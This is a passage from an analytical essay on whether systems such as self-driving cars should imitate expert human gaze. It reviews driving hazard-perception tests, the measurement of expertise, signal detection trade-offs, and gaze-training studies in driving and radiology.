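The police did not report more hazards than the other groups, but they had more frequent skin responses during dangerous clips. Later accounts of the eye movements conflict. According to Tagliabue and colleagues, the police and the matched civilians both made shorter fixations and searched more widely from left to right, so the police differed from the matched civilians only in their skin responses. Mackenzie and Harris cite the study as showing that police searched more widely than the matched civilians. The study's abstract also reports a greater spread of search for the police. Both accounts could be true if the police searched most widely on average, but the difference between them and the matched civilians was too small to be reliable.

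*Is attention captured in police pursuits?* (2003), a seminar paper by the same researchers, reported that police spent more time than the other groups looking at pedestrians, parked vehicles and side streets. The researchers examined this further in *What Attracts Attention During Police Pursuit Driving?* (2005). Jarrett (2005) explains in *Keep your eyes off the road* that experienced civilians tended to fix on the fleeing car during a chase, while the police kept checking for pedestrians and other hazards. Less experienced civilians looked less at the fleeing car, but spent the time on things like road markings. Even the police looked at side roads less during a chase than during a normal drive.

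If a developer records only how widely people search, copying the police may be almost the same as copying the matched civilians. Gaze maps would capture the extra attention to pedestrians, but the developer would also have to train on bodily signals to capture the skin responses.

It is also unclear what the skin responses mean. The researchers took them as a sign of greater sensitivity to hazards, but the clips showed police work, and officers may have reacted more strongly to scenes from their own job. Chirles and colleagues showed clips of ordinary American traffic, including some with no hazard as a check. Licensed drivers had skin responses to 35% of the hazard clips and learners to 24%, a difference that was not statistically significant with 38 people. The gap was not reliably smaller in the clips without a hazard, so more frequent responses may partly reflect general alertness.

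The police seem to be the better reference group for a car that has to watch for pedestrians while something dramatic happens ahead. The case for imitating them in everyday driving is weaker, because the experiment compared ratings, gaze and skin responses but not crash rates, and because their advantage appeared in film of their own specialised work.

### Consistency without correctness

When no trustworthy record of results exists, a developer could look for signs of skill in people's judgements themselves. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical Assessment of Expertise*, start from the idea that an expert should tell different cases apart and should treat the same case the same way twice. They combine the two requirements in a ratio, now called the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index:

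CWS = variation across different cases / variation across repeats of the same case

William Cochran, a statistician, had earlier used a similar ratio to compare rating scales.

Suppose two judges each rate the danger in two street scenes twice, on a scale from 1 to 9. One scene has a parked van that could hide a pedestrian, and the other is an empty road. Variation here means the average squared distance from the mean.

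| | Van | Empty road | Scene averages | Variation across scenes | Variation across repeats | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7, 9 | 1, 3 | 8 and 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Judge B | 5, 9 | 1, 5 | 7 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Judge A's average ratings for the two scenes are three points above and below 5, so the variation between scenes is 3² = 9. Each rating is one point from its scene's average, so the variation within a scene is 1² = 1. Judge B's ratings vary as much between two viewings of the same scene as the averages vary between scenes. On this evidence, Judge A is the better candidate for expert, and the comparison doesn't require knowing how dangerous either scene really was.

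The index has a corresponding weakness, which is that a judge can score highly by consistently applying a silly rule. Suppose a third judge believes that parked vehicles are harmless because they are not moving, and that empty roads are dangerous because people speed on them. This judge gives the van 1 and 3 and the empty road 7 and 9. Every distance from the mean is the same as Judge A's, so the index is again 9. A low score is still a good reason to doubt a judge, since someone who cannot repeat a judgement is unlikely to be reliably right.

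Applying the index to gaze would also raise a practical problem, because people remember what they have seen. Tagliabue and colleagues had 16 students ride through the same 39 risky scenes on a moped simulator twice, a week apart, and the students' skin responses to the hazards came earlier in the second session. A driver watching a familiar clip may look towards the danger sooner for the same reason, and the index would count this learning as inconsistency.

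### When experience can teach

Another approach is to ask whether people had a fair chance to become experts. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement. Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgements were often good, and Kahneman had studied the errors people make when they trust intuition, but they agreed on both conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that the cues people notice reliably predict what happens next. People also need long practice in it, with prompt and clear feedback, so that they can learn the cues. Kahneman and Klein warned against using confidence as a test, since people can feel sure when neither condition holds.

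Traffic is fairly regular. Vehicles mostly keep to lanes, and a ball rolling into the road is a good clue that a child may follow. Drivers also get excellent feedback on some parts of driving. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman gives braking for bends as an example of a skill with ideal learning conditions, because drivers find out immediately at every bend whether their speed was right.

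Feedback on where to look is much poorer. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind one parked van in 10,000. A driver who never checks has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing 1,000 vans without meeting a pedestrian. Each uneventful pass seems to confirm that looking was unnecessary. Near misses are more common than crashes and could correct the habit, but a driver who wasn't looking may not notice them.

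Drivers still learn something about latent hazards. The teenagers on the test track looked for a person hidden by a van more often after a year of driving, although few of them can have learned this from a crash. Near misses, passengers' warnings and advice from parents may have helped. Simulators can also make up for the rarity of crashes by staging many dangers and showing the consequences immediately. The students on the moped simulator had fewer accidents in the second session, though they already knew the scenes.

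A developer has more reason to trust years of driving as a sign of skill at steering and braking than as a sign of skill at searching for rare dangers. To judge how well drivers search for danger, the developer would do better to ask what feedback they received during those years. Ten years of driving to the same office may teach someone less about hidden pedestrians than a few weeks of good instruction.

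### How a layperson can choose between experts

The developer is usually not an expert driver, and experts may disagree. One instructor might tell learners to watch the front edge of a parked van, while another might tell them to look under it for feet. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson could be justified in believing one expert over another without the knowledge to assess what they say.

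Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the rival experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and past record. A layperson who cannot check the rivals' premises can still observe which one answers the other's objections, but this is weak evidence because a smooth talker may do well in debate. Credentials and bias are easier to investigate, though certificates from the institution that taught a method are little evidence that the method is right.

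Agreement seems more promising, but Goldman argues that extra experts add nothing if they would have agreed whether or not the claim was true. Suppose one instructor makes a claim and a second agrees. The odds that the claim is true should then be multiplied by

P(second agrees | claim true) / P(second agrees | claim false)

where both probabilities take the first instructor's opinion as given. If the second would agree 80% of the time when the claim is true and 40% when it is false, the odds double. If the second simply repeats whatever the first says, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay put. Twenty instructors who learned from one handbook may therefore provide little more evidence than the handbook. Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, defends giving more weight to numbers. Even someone who defers completely has chosen whom to follow, and that choice is evidence if the person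 is good at making it.

People without expertise can recognise an expert by past record if they can check that record. In Goldman's example, a layperson who cannot follow the calculation that predicts an eclipse can still see whether it happens at the stated time. Anderson (2011) is more hopeful about laypeople generally. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she argues that they can judge scientists by accessible signs such as qualifications, honesty, willingness to answer criticism, and consensus in the field. Nguyen (2020) replies in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* that some subjects offer no independent check, so people need expertise in those subjects to recognise it in others.

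Driving falls between these positions. Anyone can recognise a crash, and with enough crash records, a layperson could compare the safety of groups of drivers. But the system will learn where to look from the gaze map, and the developer can check who drives safely more easily than who directs their gaze well.

### Inferring skill from gaze

A developer could try to avoid these difficulties by having a model identify the experts. In *SkillSight*, Wu, Ashutosh and Grauman (2025) trained models to judge skill from smart-glasses recordings of people cooking, climbing, dancing, playing music and playing sports. The skill labels came from coaches, teachers and other specialists. In the largest dataset, which has four levels from novice to late expert, a model that used both video and gaze chose the right level 50.1% of the time. A smaller model that learned from it and then worked without video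 was right 44.4% of the time. Always guessing the most common level would be right 32.3% of the time.

Wu and colleagues describe the smaller model as relying solely on gaze, but its input includes head movement. It scored 41.8% with head movement alone and 41.4% with gaze direction alone, so the model could get much of the information about skill without eye tracking. In cooking, the smaller model scored 47.2%, below the 50.9% from always guessing the most common skill level. Wu and colleagues show one failure on a video of a person slicing vegetables, a task where skill lies in subtle hand movements.

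Hands appeared in 77% of the image patches around novice pianists' gaze, compared with 45% for experts, who spent more time looking at the sheet music. During a basketball layup, players the model predicted to be experts looked up at the rim, while those it predicted to be novices looked down at the ball. Because the basketball comparison groups players by the model's predictions, it shows what the model associates with expertise, which may differ from where the players whom coaches rated highly actually look.

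Experts' gaze patterns may not transfer from one field to another. *The relationship between gaze behavior, expertise, and performance* (2019), a systematic review, found that selective attention to relevant information distinguished experts in most fields, while in medicine a wider visual span was the more typical sign of expertise. The results conflicted enough that the reviewers doubted one theory could fit every field.

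Even a perfect classifier would show only that the two groups look at things differently. If someone swapped the labels "expert" and "novice" throughout the training data, the model could separate the groups just as well, but it would label the pianists who watch their hands as experts. The coaches judge which group plays better. A developer who used the model to choose a reference group would therefore select people whose gaze resembles that of the pianists the coaches rated highly, including any they overrated.

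## What counts as a hazard, and who decides

A hazard perception test could give a developer scores for choosing drivers, much as the coaches' ratings did for pianists and basketball players. But the test's makers first have to decide which events are dangerous and when a driver should notice them. A driver who worries about something else gets no credit for it. The argument for imitating experts assumes that we want their standard of correctness, and a developer who selects people by test score adopts the test makers' standard.

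### How Britain built its test

Learner drivers in Britain have had to pass a hazard perception test since November 2002. *The development of hazard perception testing* (Grayson and Sexton, 2002) describes how researchers built the test at TRL, a transport research company under contract to the government.

The definition of a hazard has changed. The National Foundation for Educational Research, which made an earlier set of tests, told viewers that a hazard was something a driver "should keep an eye on" because it could lead to an accident. TRL changed this to a situation in which a driver may have to brake or take avoiding action. The government's current guidance, *Hazard perception test*, defines a developing hazard as something that would cause you to act, for example by changing speed or direction. A parked car does not count until its indicator flashes and it starts to move away.

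These changes matter for latent hazards. The earliest definition counts a parked van that may hide a pedestrian as a hazard, but the current one does not count it as a developing hazard until something happens. A driver would score no points for responding to the van alone, even though the habit of looking at such places most clearly distinguishes experienced drivers in the gaze studies. The current definition also depends on who is driving, because a cautious driver would slow down for the van and a bolder one would not.

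TRL's researchers next wrote a blueprint for good clips. The hazard had to develop into a real one, drivers had to be able to anticipate it by scanning ahead or to the side, and quick reactions alone could not be enough. Three people, whom Grayson and Sexton call "experts" in quotation marks, applied the blueprint to the earlier clips and agreed on 13.

TRL also needed new film. Ordinary drives produced few hazards, partly because the driver of the film car drove safely, so trainers from the Driving Standards Agency, the government body then responsible for driving tests, helped to stage events. Because of the risk, the project staged no events with children.

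TRL's experts and the project's steering group chose 54 clips and tried them on about 450 people: learners, drivers with less than two years' experience and drivers with at least ten. To set the time window in which a response scores, the researchers looked at when people had pressed the key and what was happening on film at that moment. The window opens when the hazard starts to develop and closes once it is obvious. If it opens at time a and closes at time b, a press at time t between them earns

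score = 5 − ⌊5(t − a) / (b − a)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. In a four-second window, a press after one second earns 4 points and a press after three and a half seconds earns 1. A press outside the window earns nothing.

In one clip, a cyclist comes out of a side road, disappears behind a van and reappears in the path of an oncoming vehicle. The researchers timed the event from when the cyclist first came into view. Learners averaged 1.85 points, new drivers 2.06 and experienced drivers 2.50.

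The researchers then compared the groups on all 65 events they identified in the clips. Sixteen events distinguished all three groups from one another, and another 22 distinguished the experienced drivers from everyone else. The researchers drew on these 38 events for the new tests and set aside the other 27.

The national version followed the same steps on a larger scale. The agency filmed more than 650 clips, which its senior examiners and TRL reviewed. About 390 went to trial, where roughly 150 people at each of three experience levels saw each clip. The clips that distinguished between the three levels went into 20 versions of the test.

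### What the choice of clips leaves out

Known-groups validation means calling a test valid because it separates groups already assumed to differ in skill. Grayson and Sexton acknowledge that a perfect clip would separate drivers at high and low risk of accidents, and that they used experience as a proxy for risk.

Chance cannot explain their results. If experience made no difference, about three of the 65 events would have separated the groups at the usual 5% level, but 38 did, with experienced drivers responding earlier. But a test assembled this way cannot reveal what experienced drivers do badly. In the junction experiment described earlier, experienced drivers looked at oncoming motorcycles more briefly than novices did. A clip that exposed this habit might favour novices, and the selection procedure would then remove that clip.

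TRL rechecked the British hazard perception test after the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency replaced the filmed clips with computer-generated versions. In *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025) showed 18 of the new hazards to 105 experienced drivers and 73 learners. On a scale from 0 to 100, with higher scores for earlier responses, the experienced drivers averaged 55.6 and the learners 48.3. The learners did better on two hazards, by 44.6 to 31.8 on one and 69.9 to 64.3 on the other.

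Helman and colleagues suggest that learners may have recognised the unusual combination of events in one of these clips from similar practice materials. The researchers had no explanation for the other clip, which showed an ordinary event. They say such clips could be considered for replacement if the pattern persists in larger samples. Replacing them would be sensible if they are faulty, but if learners are noticing something that experienced drivers overlook, it would remove the evidence of that. The earlier British tests also gave some sign that clips which separated drivers well by experience separated them poorly by accident history.

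Victoria, in Australia, instead based its test on an analysis of accidents in which young drivers were over-represented, according to Grayson and Sexton. People watched 12 seven-second clips and touched the screen to show if and when they would begin a manoeuvre, such as overtaking or pulling into a gap. Sometimes the correct response was not to touch the screen. Crash records are an independent guide to which situations matter, but someone still has to decide when it is right to begin a manoeuvre.

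Queensland's government put the work out to tender in 2007. Three University of Queensland researchers, Mark Horswill, Andrew Hill and Mark Wetton, designed the test that the state introduced in 2008, according to the university's *Perception at the wheel*. New drivers had to pass it to move from the first stage of a provisional licence to the second (University of Queensland, 2008).

The three designers published five principles for such tests in 2011, which Raftery and Wundersitz (2026) summarise in *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*. One principle is to show genuine driving situations. Staged scenes may lack the clues that come before a real hazard, and they may favour drivers who resemble the people who made the test. This is a reasonable worry about the British method, since professional driving trainers helped to stage its hazards. Raftery and Wundersitz point out that real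 footage is also limited, because a test can include only what happened while the camera was running.

### Skill and caution

Even when everyone agrees which events are hazards, two drivers can be equally good at telling danger from safety and still respond differently. Suppose two drivers see many dangerous and many safe scenes. Driver A responds to 84% of the dangerous scenes (hits) and 16% of the safe ones (false alarms). Driver B responds to 69% of the dangerous scenes and 7% of the safe ones.

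Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates skill from response threshold. It assumes that each scene gives a driver some impression of danger, which varies from scene to scene along a bell curve, and that dangerous scenes give stronger impressions on average. The driver responds when the impression exceeds a threshold. If H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then

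skill: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

caution: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the driver is better at telling dangerous scenes from safe ones. A higher c means the driver needs more evidence before responding. The last two rows of the table are based on an assumed rate of 10 dangerous scenes in every 1,000.

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 84% | 69% |
| False alarms | 16% | 7% |
| Skill, d′ | 0.99 + 0.99 ≈ 1.99 | 0.50 + 1.48 ≈ 1.97 |
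| Threshold, c | 0 | 0.49 |
| Dangers missed per 1,000 scenes | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Needless responses per 1,000 scenes | 158 | 69 |

The two drivers are almost equally skilled, but A is more cautious. A car that copied A would catch 1.5 more dangers per 1,000 scenes than a car that copied B, but would also slow down needlessly 89 more times. That is about 59 needless slowdowns per extra danger caught, so A is the better model only if missing a danger is more than about 59 times as bad as a needless slowdown. Researchers can measure how often scenes are dangerous, but deciding how much delay to accept for a little more safety is a value judgment.

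The British scoring rules favour A. Drivers lose no points for wrong clicks, although they score zero for a clip if they click continuously or in a pattern. A car driver's test has 15 hazards and a pass mark of 44 out of 75. If each hit earned 4 points, A would average about 50 and pass, while B would average about 41 and fail. On a test that had equal numbers of dangerous and safe clips and counted every mistake equally, A would score 84% and B 81%. A developer could therefore mistake a difference in caution for a difference in skill from the British scores.

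Real drivers differ in caution. *Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response* (Sun and Hua, 2019) cites an experiment in which untrained novices responded more slowly than experienced drivers and trained novices because they needed more evidence before calling a situation hazardous. Crundall and Kroll suspected that among firefighters it is the experienced ones who need more evidence, so the effect of experience on this threshold may depend on the setting.

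Gaze involves a similar trade-off, because a driver who gives more attention to unlikely dangers has less left for everything else.

### The same film in different countries

Drivers who constantly meet dangers may get used to them and wait longer before pressing the button in a reaction-time test. In *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, Wu, Sun and Gu (2021) give this as a reason why such tests may fail to separate new and experienced drivers in countries such as China. If both groups wait longer, their response times may be similar even when the experienced drivers understand the scene better.

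They therefore built a prediction test like the one the fire-engine drivers took. Two traffic psychologists reduced 300 clips filmed in the city of Dalian to 42. Two other experts chose where each clip should stop, and the researchers dropped seven clips on which these two disagreed too much, leaving 35 (36 according to the abstract). The viewers were 54 new drivers, with less than two years' experience, and 47 experienced drivers, with at least three. They wrote down what the hazard was, where it was and what would happen next, and two expert drivers evaluated the answers.

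Wu and colleagues removed clips that were too hard, had very uneven scores or did not fit well with the rest, which left 20 in the final test. They did not select clips for how well they separated the two groups, so the experienced drivers' advantage was not built in as it was in Britain. Experienced drivers averaged 4.65 points out of 6 per clip, compared with 3.44 for new drivers. Experience accounted for 45% of the variation in scores, but for only about 9% of what remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex and education.

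The same people also took a button test, which did separate the groups: experienced drivers responded after 1.69 seconds on average and new drivers after 1.94. Experience accounted for 8% of the variation. Wu and colleagues conclude that the prediction test separates the groups better. But they don't give an age-adjusted figure for the button test, so some of the prediction test's advantage may come from the ten-year age gap between the groups.

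Comparing countries directly gives better evidence about thresholds. In *A comparison of hazard perception and hazard prediction tests*, Ventsislavova, Crundall and colleagues (2019) showed more than 300 drivers from China, Spain and the United Kingdom film from all three countries. British drivers reported more hazards than Chinese drivers on the button test, which did not separate experienced from inexperienced drivers. When other drivers had to predict what would happen next, the experienced ones did better and nationality made no difference. The researchers concluded that culture affects the threshold for responding but not the ability to predict hazards.

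Raftery and Wundersitz doubt part of this because nobody had checked beforehand that the button test was valid. The clips may be the reason it failed to separate drivers by experience. Reaction-time tests can work in China. Sun and Hua tested 40 new and 35 experienced drivers there, and the experienced drivers responded faster to both fully visible and temporarily hidden hazards. Three expert drivers had set the scoring windows. But a weak test does not easily explain why British and Chinese drivers who watched the same clips reported different numbers of hazards.

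A developer might respond by using a prediction test to choose people, so that local thresholds have no influence. In *Adapting hazard perception testing to the Czech driving context*, Ventsislavova, Sucha and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 225 Czech drivers to either a prediction test or a button test. Both tests separated new from experienced drivers, but only the button test separated drivers who had been in collisions from those who had not, with the collision group responding more slowly. The researchers suggest that the two groups saw much the same things but differed in what they decided afterwards. Crundall and Kroll, however, had found that only the prediction test identified fire-engine drivers with fewer collisions. It is therefore unclear whether removing the threshold removes a bias or part of what makes a driver safe.

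Local thresholds may also suit local traffic. Where pedestrians routinely step into the road and wait for a gap, a car that stopped for each of them might hardly move, and drivers behind might not expect it to stop. A threshold that suits those roads could be dangerous elsewhere. A developer who recruits drivers in one country and sells cars in another would have to choose which standard to use.

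### Drivers, professionals and passengers

Standards also vary with a person's role. DVSA's *Hazard perception clips get a modern makeover* lists pass marks of 44 out of 75 for car drivers and motorcyclists, 57 out of 75 for trainee driving instructors, and 67 out of 100 for lorry and bus drivers. The definition of a developing hazard is the same for all groups, but trainee instructors have to spot more of the hazards or spot them earlier.

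The vehicle can affect the timing as well. Sun and Hua's windows closed when a response would come too late to prevent a collision. A loaded lorry takes longer to stop than a car, so its window should close earlier. According to QUT's *Heavy Vehicle Hazard Perception Test (HV HPT)*, Australia's existing tests were for lighter vehicles, and Austroads, the association of road agencies, commissioned a separate test for heavy vehicles.

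As cars drive themselves, more of the people in them will be passengers. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles*, explored whether passengers' brain responses could help such a car recognise danger. They recorded EEG from 15 people watching simulated traffic from inside a car, and could use the data from 11. Participants didn't need driving experience because the researchers were studying them as passengers.

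The experimenters decided in advance what was dangerous. They labelled a situation risky during the five seconds before another road user might make a hazardous move, and dangerous once the move began. They counted a pedestrian who suddenly crossed as a high risk and one who stayed on the pavement as a low risk. A model then learned to predict these labels from brain activity. Its accuracy, averaged over the categories so that guessing would score 50%, was 95.3% for separating risky from safe situations and 85.0% for identifying danger. For people whose recordings it had not been trained on, its accuracy for danger fell to 64.9%.

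Passengers' standards may well differ from drivers', since passengers cannot brake and may want a larger gap to the car in front. Yang and colleagues report that some participants tolerated shorter following distances than others, which weakened the average brain response to events involving the car ahead. But they did not compare passengers with drivers, and they scored the model against their own labels. If a passenger stayed calm during an event labelled dangerous and the model correctly detected this, the model's answer would count as an error. A car trained this way would learn the experimenters' standard even though the signals came from passengers.

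The labels also leave out some people's safety. Yang and colleagues define danger by whether the driver would need to respond, and the British definition likewise covers what would make you act, so a cyclist whom another driver is about to hit on the far side of the road might not count. The British clips show only correct driving by the film car, so viewers never have to notice a danger their own car is creating. Castro, Ventsislavova and colleagues, in *Risky Decision-Making and Hazard Prediction are Negatively Related*, treat a driver's own risky decisions, such as overtaking illegally, as something to assess separately.

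A developer who considers everyone's safety still has to decide how much weight to give each person's. Suppose that braking hard whenever a pedestrian might step out causes three injuries inside the car and one outside per million such encounters, because vehicles behind sometimes fail to stop. Slowing gently causes one injury inside and four outside. Braking hard causes fewer injuries in total, four rather than five. But a developer who treated an injury outside the car as half as bad as one inside would get a weighted total of 3.5 for braking hard and 3 for slowing gently, and would choose to slow gently. Drivers could also choose differently because they weigh their own safety against other people's differently, but a record of their braking would not show the reason.

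### When no later event can settle the matter

In driving, researchers can count the crashes and delays that each standard leads to, even if they disagree about how to weigh them, but moral judgement has no equivalent outcomes to count. Suppose someone serves a friend a dish containing peanuts without knowing about the friend's allergy, and the friend falls ill. One person thinks the cook was wrong not to ask, another thinks an honest mistake deserves no blame, and nothing that happens later will show which of them was right.

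The project that Mineault and colleagues cite as a null result trained language models on brain scans of people making judgements of this kind. The people read short scenarios involving deliberate and accidental wrongdoing, then rated how moral the behaviour was on a four-point scale. The researchers represented brain activity as 1,024 numbers, one per brain region, and trained four language models to predict those numbers from the text of the scenario. They also trained the models on everyday moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark, and compared the results with those of models trained on ETHICS alone.

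Adding the scans did not consistently improve any model. One model gained about 1 percentage point on the harder questions and 2.5 points on the standard ones, but these gains were within the margin of error. The models' internal activity also did not come to resemble the brain data more closely, so the models may have learned little from the scans. The researchers did not consider the result strong evidence that brain data cannot help.

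A better result would also have been hard to interpret. The ETHICS answer key records what other people judged acceptable, so a higher score would have shown closer agreement with those people, not that the people in the scanner judged well. The researchers did not assume that any participant was always right. They also left the scans of autistic participants out of the training data. Whatever the reason, this was a choice about whose moral judgement the models would learn from, and no benchmark score could have shown whether it was right.

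## Whether expert looking causes expert performance

Copying where good drivers look helps only if looking there is part of what makes them good drivers. Comparing experts with novices cannot show whether it is, because the two groups also differ in many other ways. Better evidence comes from experiments that change where novices look and then measure how well they perform.

### Two causal stories

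Expert looking may cause good performance. Years of driving teach someone to check the front edge of a parked van, which lets them see a pedestrian in time to brake. Alternatively, knowledge may cause both the looking and the performance. An experienced driver may know to look at the van and to slow down, but avoid the crash only because they slowed down.

A simple model shows how an experiment could tell these apart. Let A be how expert-like a person's looking is and K their knowledge of the task, each running from 0 for a typical novice to 1 for a typical expert. Suppose that performance is

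P = P₀ + bA + cK + dAK

where P₀ is the novice's performance, b is what looking adds by itself, and c is what knowledge adds by itself. The last term, d, is an extra gain from having both, since people may need knowledge to make use of what they see. Experts outperform novices by b + c + d. Teaching novices only to look like experts raises A to 1 and leaves K at 0, so it adds b.

Suppose experts outscore novices by 30 points on a test, and the novices are then shown where to look. If looking produces the performance, the novices should gain nearly 30 points. If knowledge produces both the looking and the performance, they should gain almost nothing. If most of the lead comes from combining expert looking with knowledge, expert looking will do little for people who know nothing about the task and a lot for people who know something.

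Such an experiment is hard to run cleanly because telling a learner to look at the van's edge usually also tells them that someone may be behind it, which changes K as well as A. The researchers also have to measure something other than looking, or they will learn only that the training changed where people look.

### Teaching young drivers where to look

Most of the driving experiments have this second problem. *Latent Hazard Anticipation in Young Drivers*, a 2018 meta-analysis, covers 19 studies that trained young drivers to anticipate latent hazards, all of which used eye movements to measure improvement. Programmes that showed the road both from above and from the driver's seat worked better than those with only one view. Drivers aged 18 to 21 gained more than those aged 16 or 17. *The efficacy of hazard perception training and education*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Prabhakharan, Bennett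 and colleagues, found moderate to large effects on hazard perception, though the training methods and measures varied considerably. Young drivers can evidently learn to look for latent hazards, but that doesn't establish that they crash less as a result.

The programme with the best evidence is Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT), which researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst developed. Trainees see a series of pictures from the view of a driver approaching a hazard, click on the places they would watch, and get feedback when they miss one. In *Evaluation of an Updated Version of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*, Thomas, Korbelak and colleagues (2017) gave 205 new and experienced drivers either an updated version or a placebo programme, then sent them on a 2.3-mile drive in real traffic. Trained drivers looked at an average of 19.0 of the places the researchers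 had chosen in advance, compared with 15.3 for the placebo group. Some drivers also described aloud what they saw and thought about, and training made no difference to how many of the important things they mentioned. This is weak evidence that training changed where people looked more than what they thought about, because drivers don't mention everything they notice.

Yamani, Biçaksiz and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of a Gaze-Based Training Intervention*, came closer to teaching expert looking by itself. They divided 36 drivers aged 18 to 21 into three groups. One watched a 10-minute video of driving scenes marked with an expert's eye movements, one completed RAPT, and one completed RAPT and then watched the video. In a simulator afterwards, the video group looked correctly towards latent hazards 43% of the time, the RAPT group 61%, and the group that had both 85%.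 There was no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the video alone had any effect. In an earlier road test that Yamani and colleagues cite, drivers with placebo training scored 37%. If that is a fair baseline, the video added about 6 points for drivers with no other training and 24 for those who had already learned where to expect hidden hazards, which would point to a large d.

However, the study again measured where people looked. Yamani and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows whether a video of an average driver's eye movements would have worked as well.

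### Crashes after training

A much larger study by Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016), *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*, did count crashes. It followed 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 for a year after they passed their driving test at one of six licensing offices in California. Each office offered RAPT in one week and only the programme's opening test in the next, so drivers were grouped by the week they passed. The training took about eight minutes.

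The trained drivers averaged 0.082 crashes each over the year and the others 0.089. Chance could easily produce this difference of about 8%. The reported standard errors imply a 95% interval from roughly 25% fewer crashes to 13% more, so the study could have missed a worthwhile benefit. The table shows that results differed for men and women. Its scores are the average number of hazards, out of nine, that trained drivers identified.

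| | Score before training | Score after training | Crashes compared with untrained drivers | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.28 | 7.08 | 23.7% fewer | .019 |
| Women | 1.66 | 6.45 | 10.7% more | .457 |

The result for men is the best evidence in these studies that teaching people where to look can prevent crashes, but it is fragile. The difference between the effects on men and women was barely significant (p = .047) in the statistical model the researchers chose from five, and a separate analysis of the time until each driver's first crash found no effect. Thomas and colleagues suggest that men drive more and faster, so training had more crashes to prevent, or that men learn more from computer-based training. The second explanation fits the scores poorly, since men and women both improved by 4.8 hazards.

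The equal gains also count against the idea that learning where to look prevented the men's crashes, because the women learned it too. Among all the trained drivers, neither final scores nor improvement was related to crashes. The test may be part of the reason, because it was identical before and after training, and the researchers say it may simply measure how well people remember where to click. They conclude that the mechanism behind the men's result is unknown.

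Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes (2026), in *Training for the unexpected*, used 15 years of data on 2,372 Dutch learners who had lessons in driving simulators. Some also had about four hours of training in where to look and how to anticipate hazards, including virtual crashes. Of the learners with this extra training, 64% passed the driving exam on the first attempt, compared with 52% of the others. They also needed about four fewer hours of lessons on the road. In their first year of driving alone, 10% of them reported an accident, compared with 9% of the others.

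Perhaps visible checking does more to help learners pass the driving test than to prevent crashes. The study cannot establish this, because the learners were not assigned at random and only 124 drivers with the extra training answered the question about first-year accidents. The first author also works for the company that supplies the simulators, although that would give little reason to report a null result on accidents.

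### Whose search helps on a chest X-ray

Medical imaging allows a more direct test, because researchers can show people someone else's eye movements and check their answers against known abnormalities. In *Viewing Another Person's Eye Movements Improves Identification of Pulmonary Nodules*, Litchfield, Ball and colleagues (2010) showed radiographers, who take medical images, the eye movements of radiologists, the doctors who interpret those images. The radiographers looked for nodules, small spots on the lung that can be an early sign of cancer. Before marking an X-ray, they spent 20 seconds watching a moving circle that showed where another person had looked on it. The circle grew larger the longer that person looked at one place.

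The researchers scored people by how reliably they gave real nodules higher confidence ratings than false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tested five radiologists and five first-year radiography students to choose whose gaze to show, and picked the best radiologist, who scored 0.79, and the worst student, who scored 0.66.

In the first experiment, 24 novice and 24 experienced radiographers did better after watching the expert's or the student's search than after looking at the X-ray for 20 seconds without help. The novices' average rose from 0.54 to 0.60 and the experienced group's from 0.57 to 0.59. Whose search they watched made no significant difference.

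To test whether any moving circle would help by making people more alert, the second experiment included participants who saw the eye movements of a person looking at abstract patterns but were told to expect an expert radiologist's. Novices who saw these scored 0.66, the same as those who saw no eye movements, while novices who saw the real expert's search scored 0.79. The expert's search brought novices level with radiographers who had at least five years' experience, who scored between 0.75 and 0.78 whatever they saw.

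The third experiment widened the gap in expertise between the people whose gaze students watched. Forty first-year students each saw one of four sets of eye movements, and the researchers told every student that the eye movements came from an expert.

| Whose eye movements students saw | That person's own score | Share of their gaze time on nodules | Students' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert searching for nodules | 0.79 | 27.7% | 0.75 |
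| Untrained person searching for nodules | 0.51 | 27.8% | 0.72 |
| Untrained person with no task | not scored | 3.8% | 0.62 |
| Expert's search, shown on the wrong X-ray | 0.79 | 6.1% | 0.61 |

The untrained searcher had seen only five practice examples and scored barely above chance, yet students who watched this person search did about as well as those who watched the expert. This may be because the two searchers spent almost exactly the same share of their time looking at nodules, as the third column shows, although they drew different conclusions from what they saw.

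This is evidence against the idea that expert looking is enough for expert performance, since the untrained searcher looked in the right places and still did badly. There is more support for the idea that looking matters, since the students had some training and directing them to the right places improved their answers. In the model, d seems to be substantial for this task, but the looking that helped did not have to come from an expert.

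A developer might conclude that they need not pay to record radiologists' gaze. On this evidence, telling people what to search for and recording them on the images the system will learn from matter more than whether those people are radiologists. The expert's eye movements did not help the students when shown on the wrong X-ray, even though the rhythm and long pauses were the same. A model that matched only general features of expert gaze, such as its spread or typical fixation length, might gain as little as the students did.

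The first reason not to go further than this is that the comparison is small. Each set of eye movements came from one person, and only ten students saw each set. The 95% interval for the expert's advantage over the untrained searcher, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, runs from about −0.04 to 0.10. The upper end is as large as the benefit of watching the untrained searcher instead of the person with no task. Litchfield and colleagues found no sign that the expert's gaze was better than the untrained searcher's, but they did not show that the two were equivalent.

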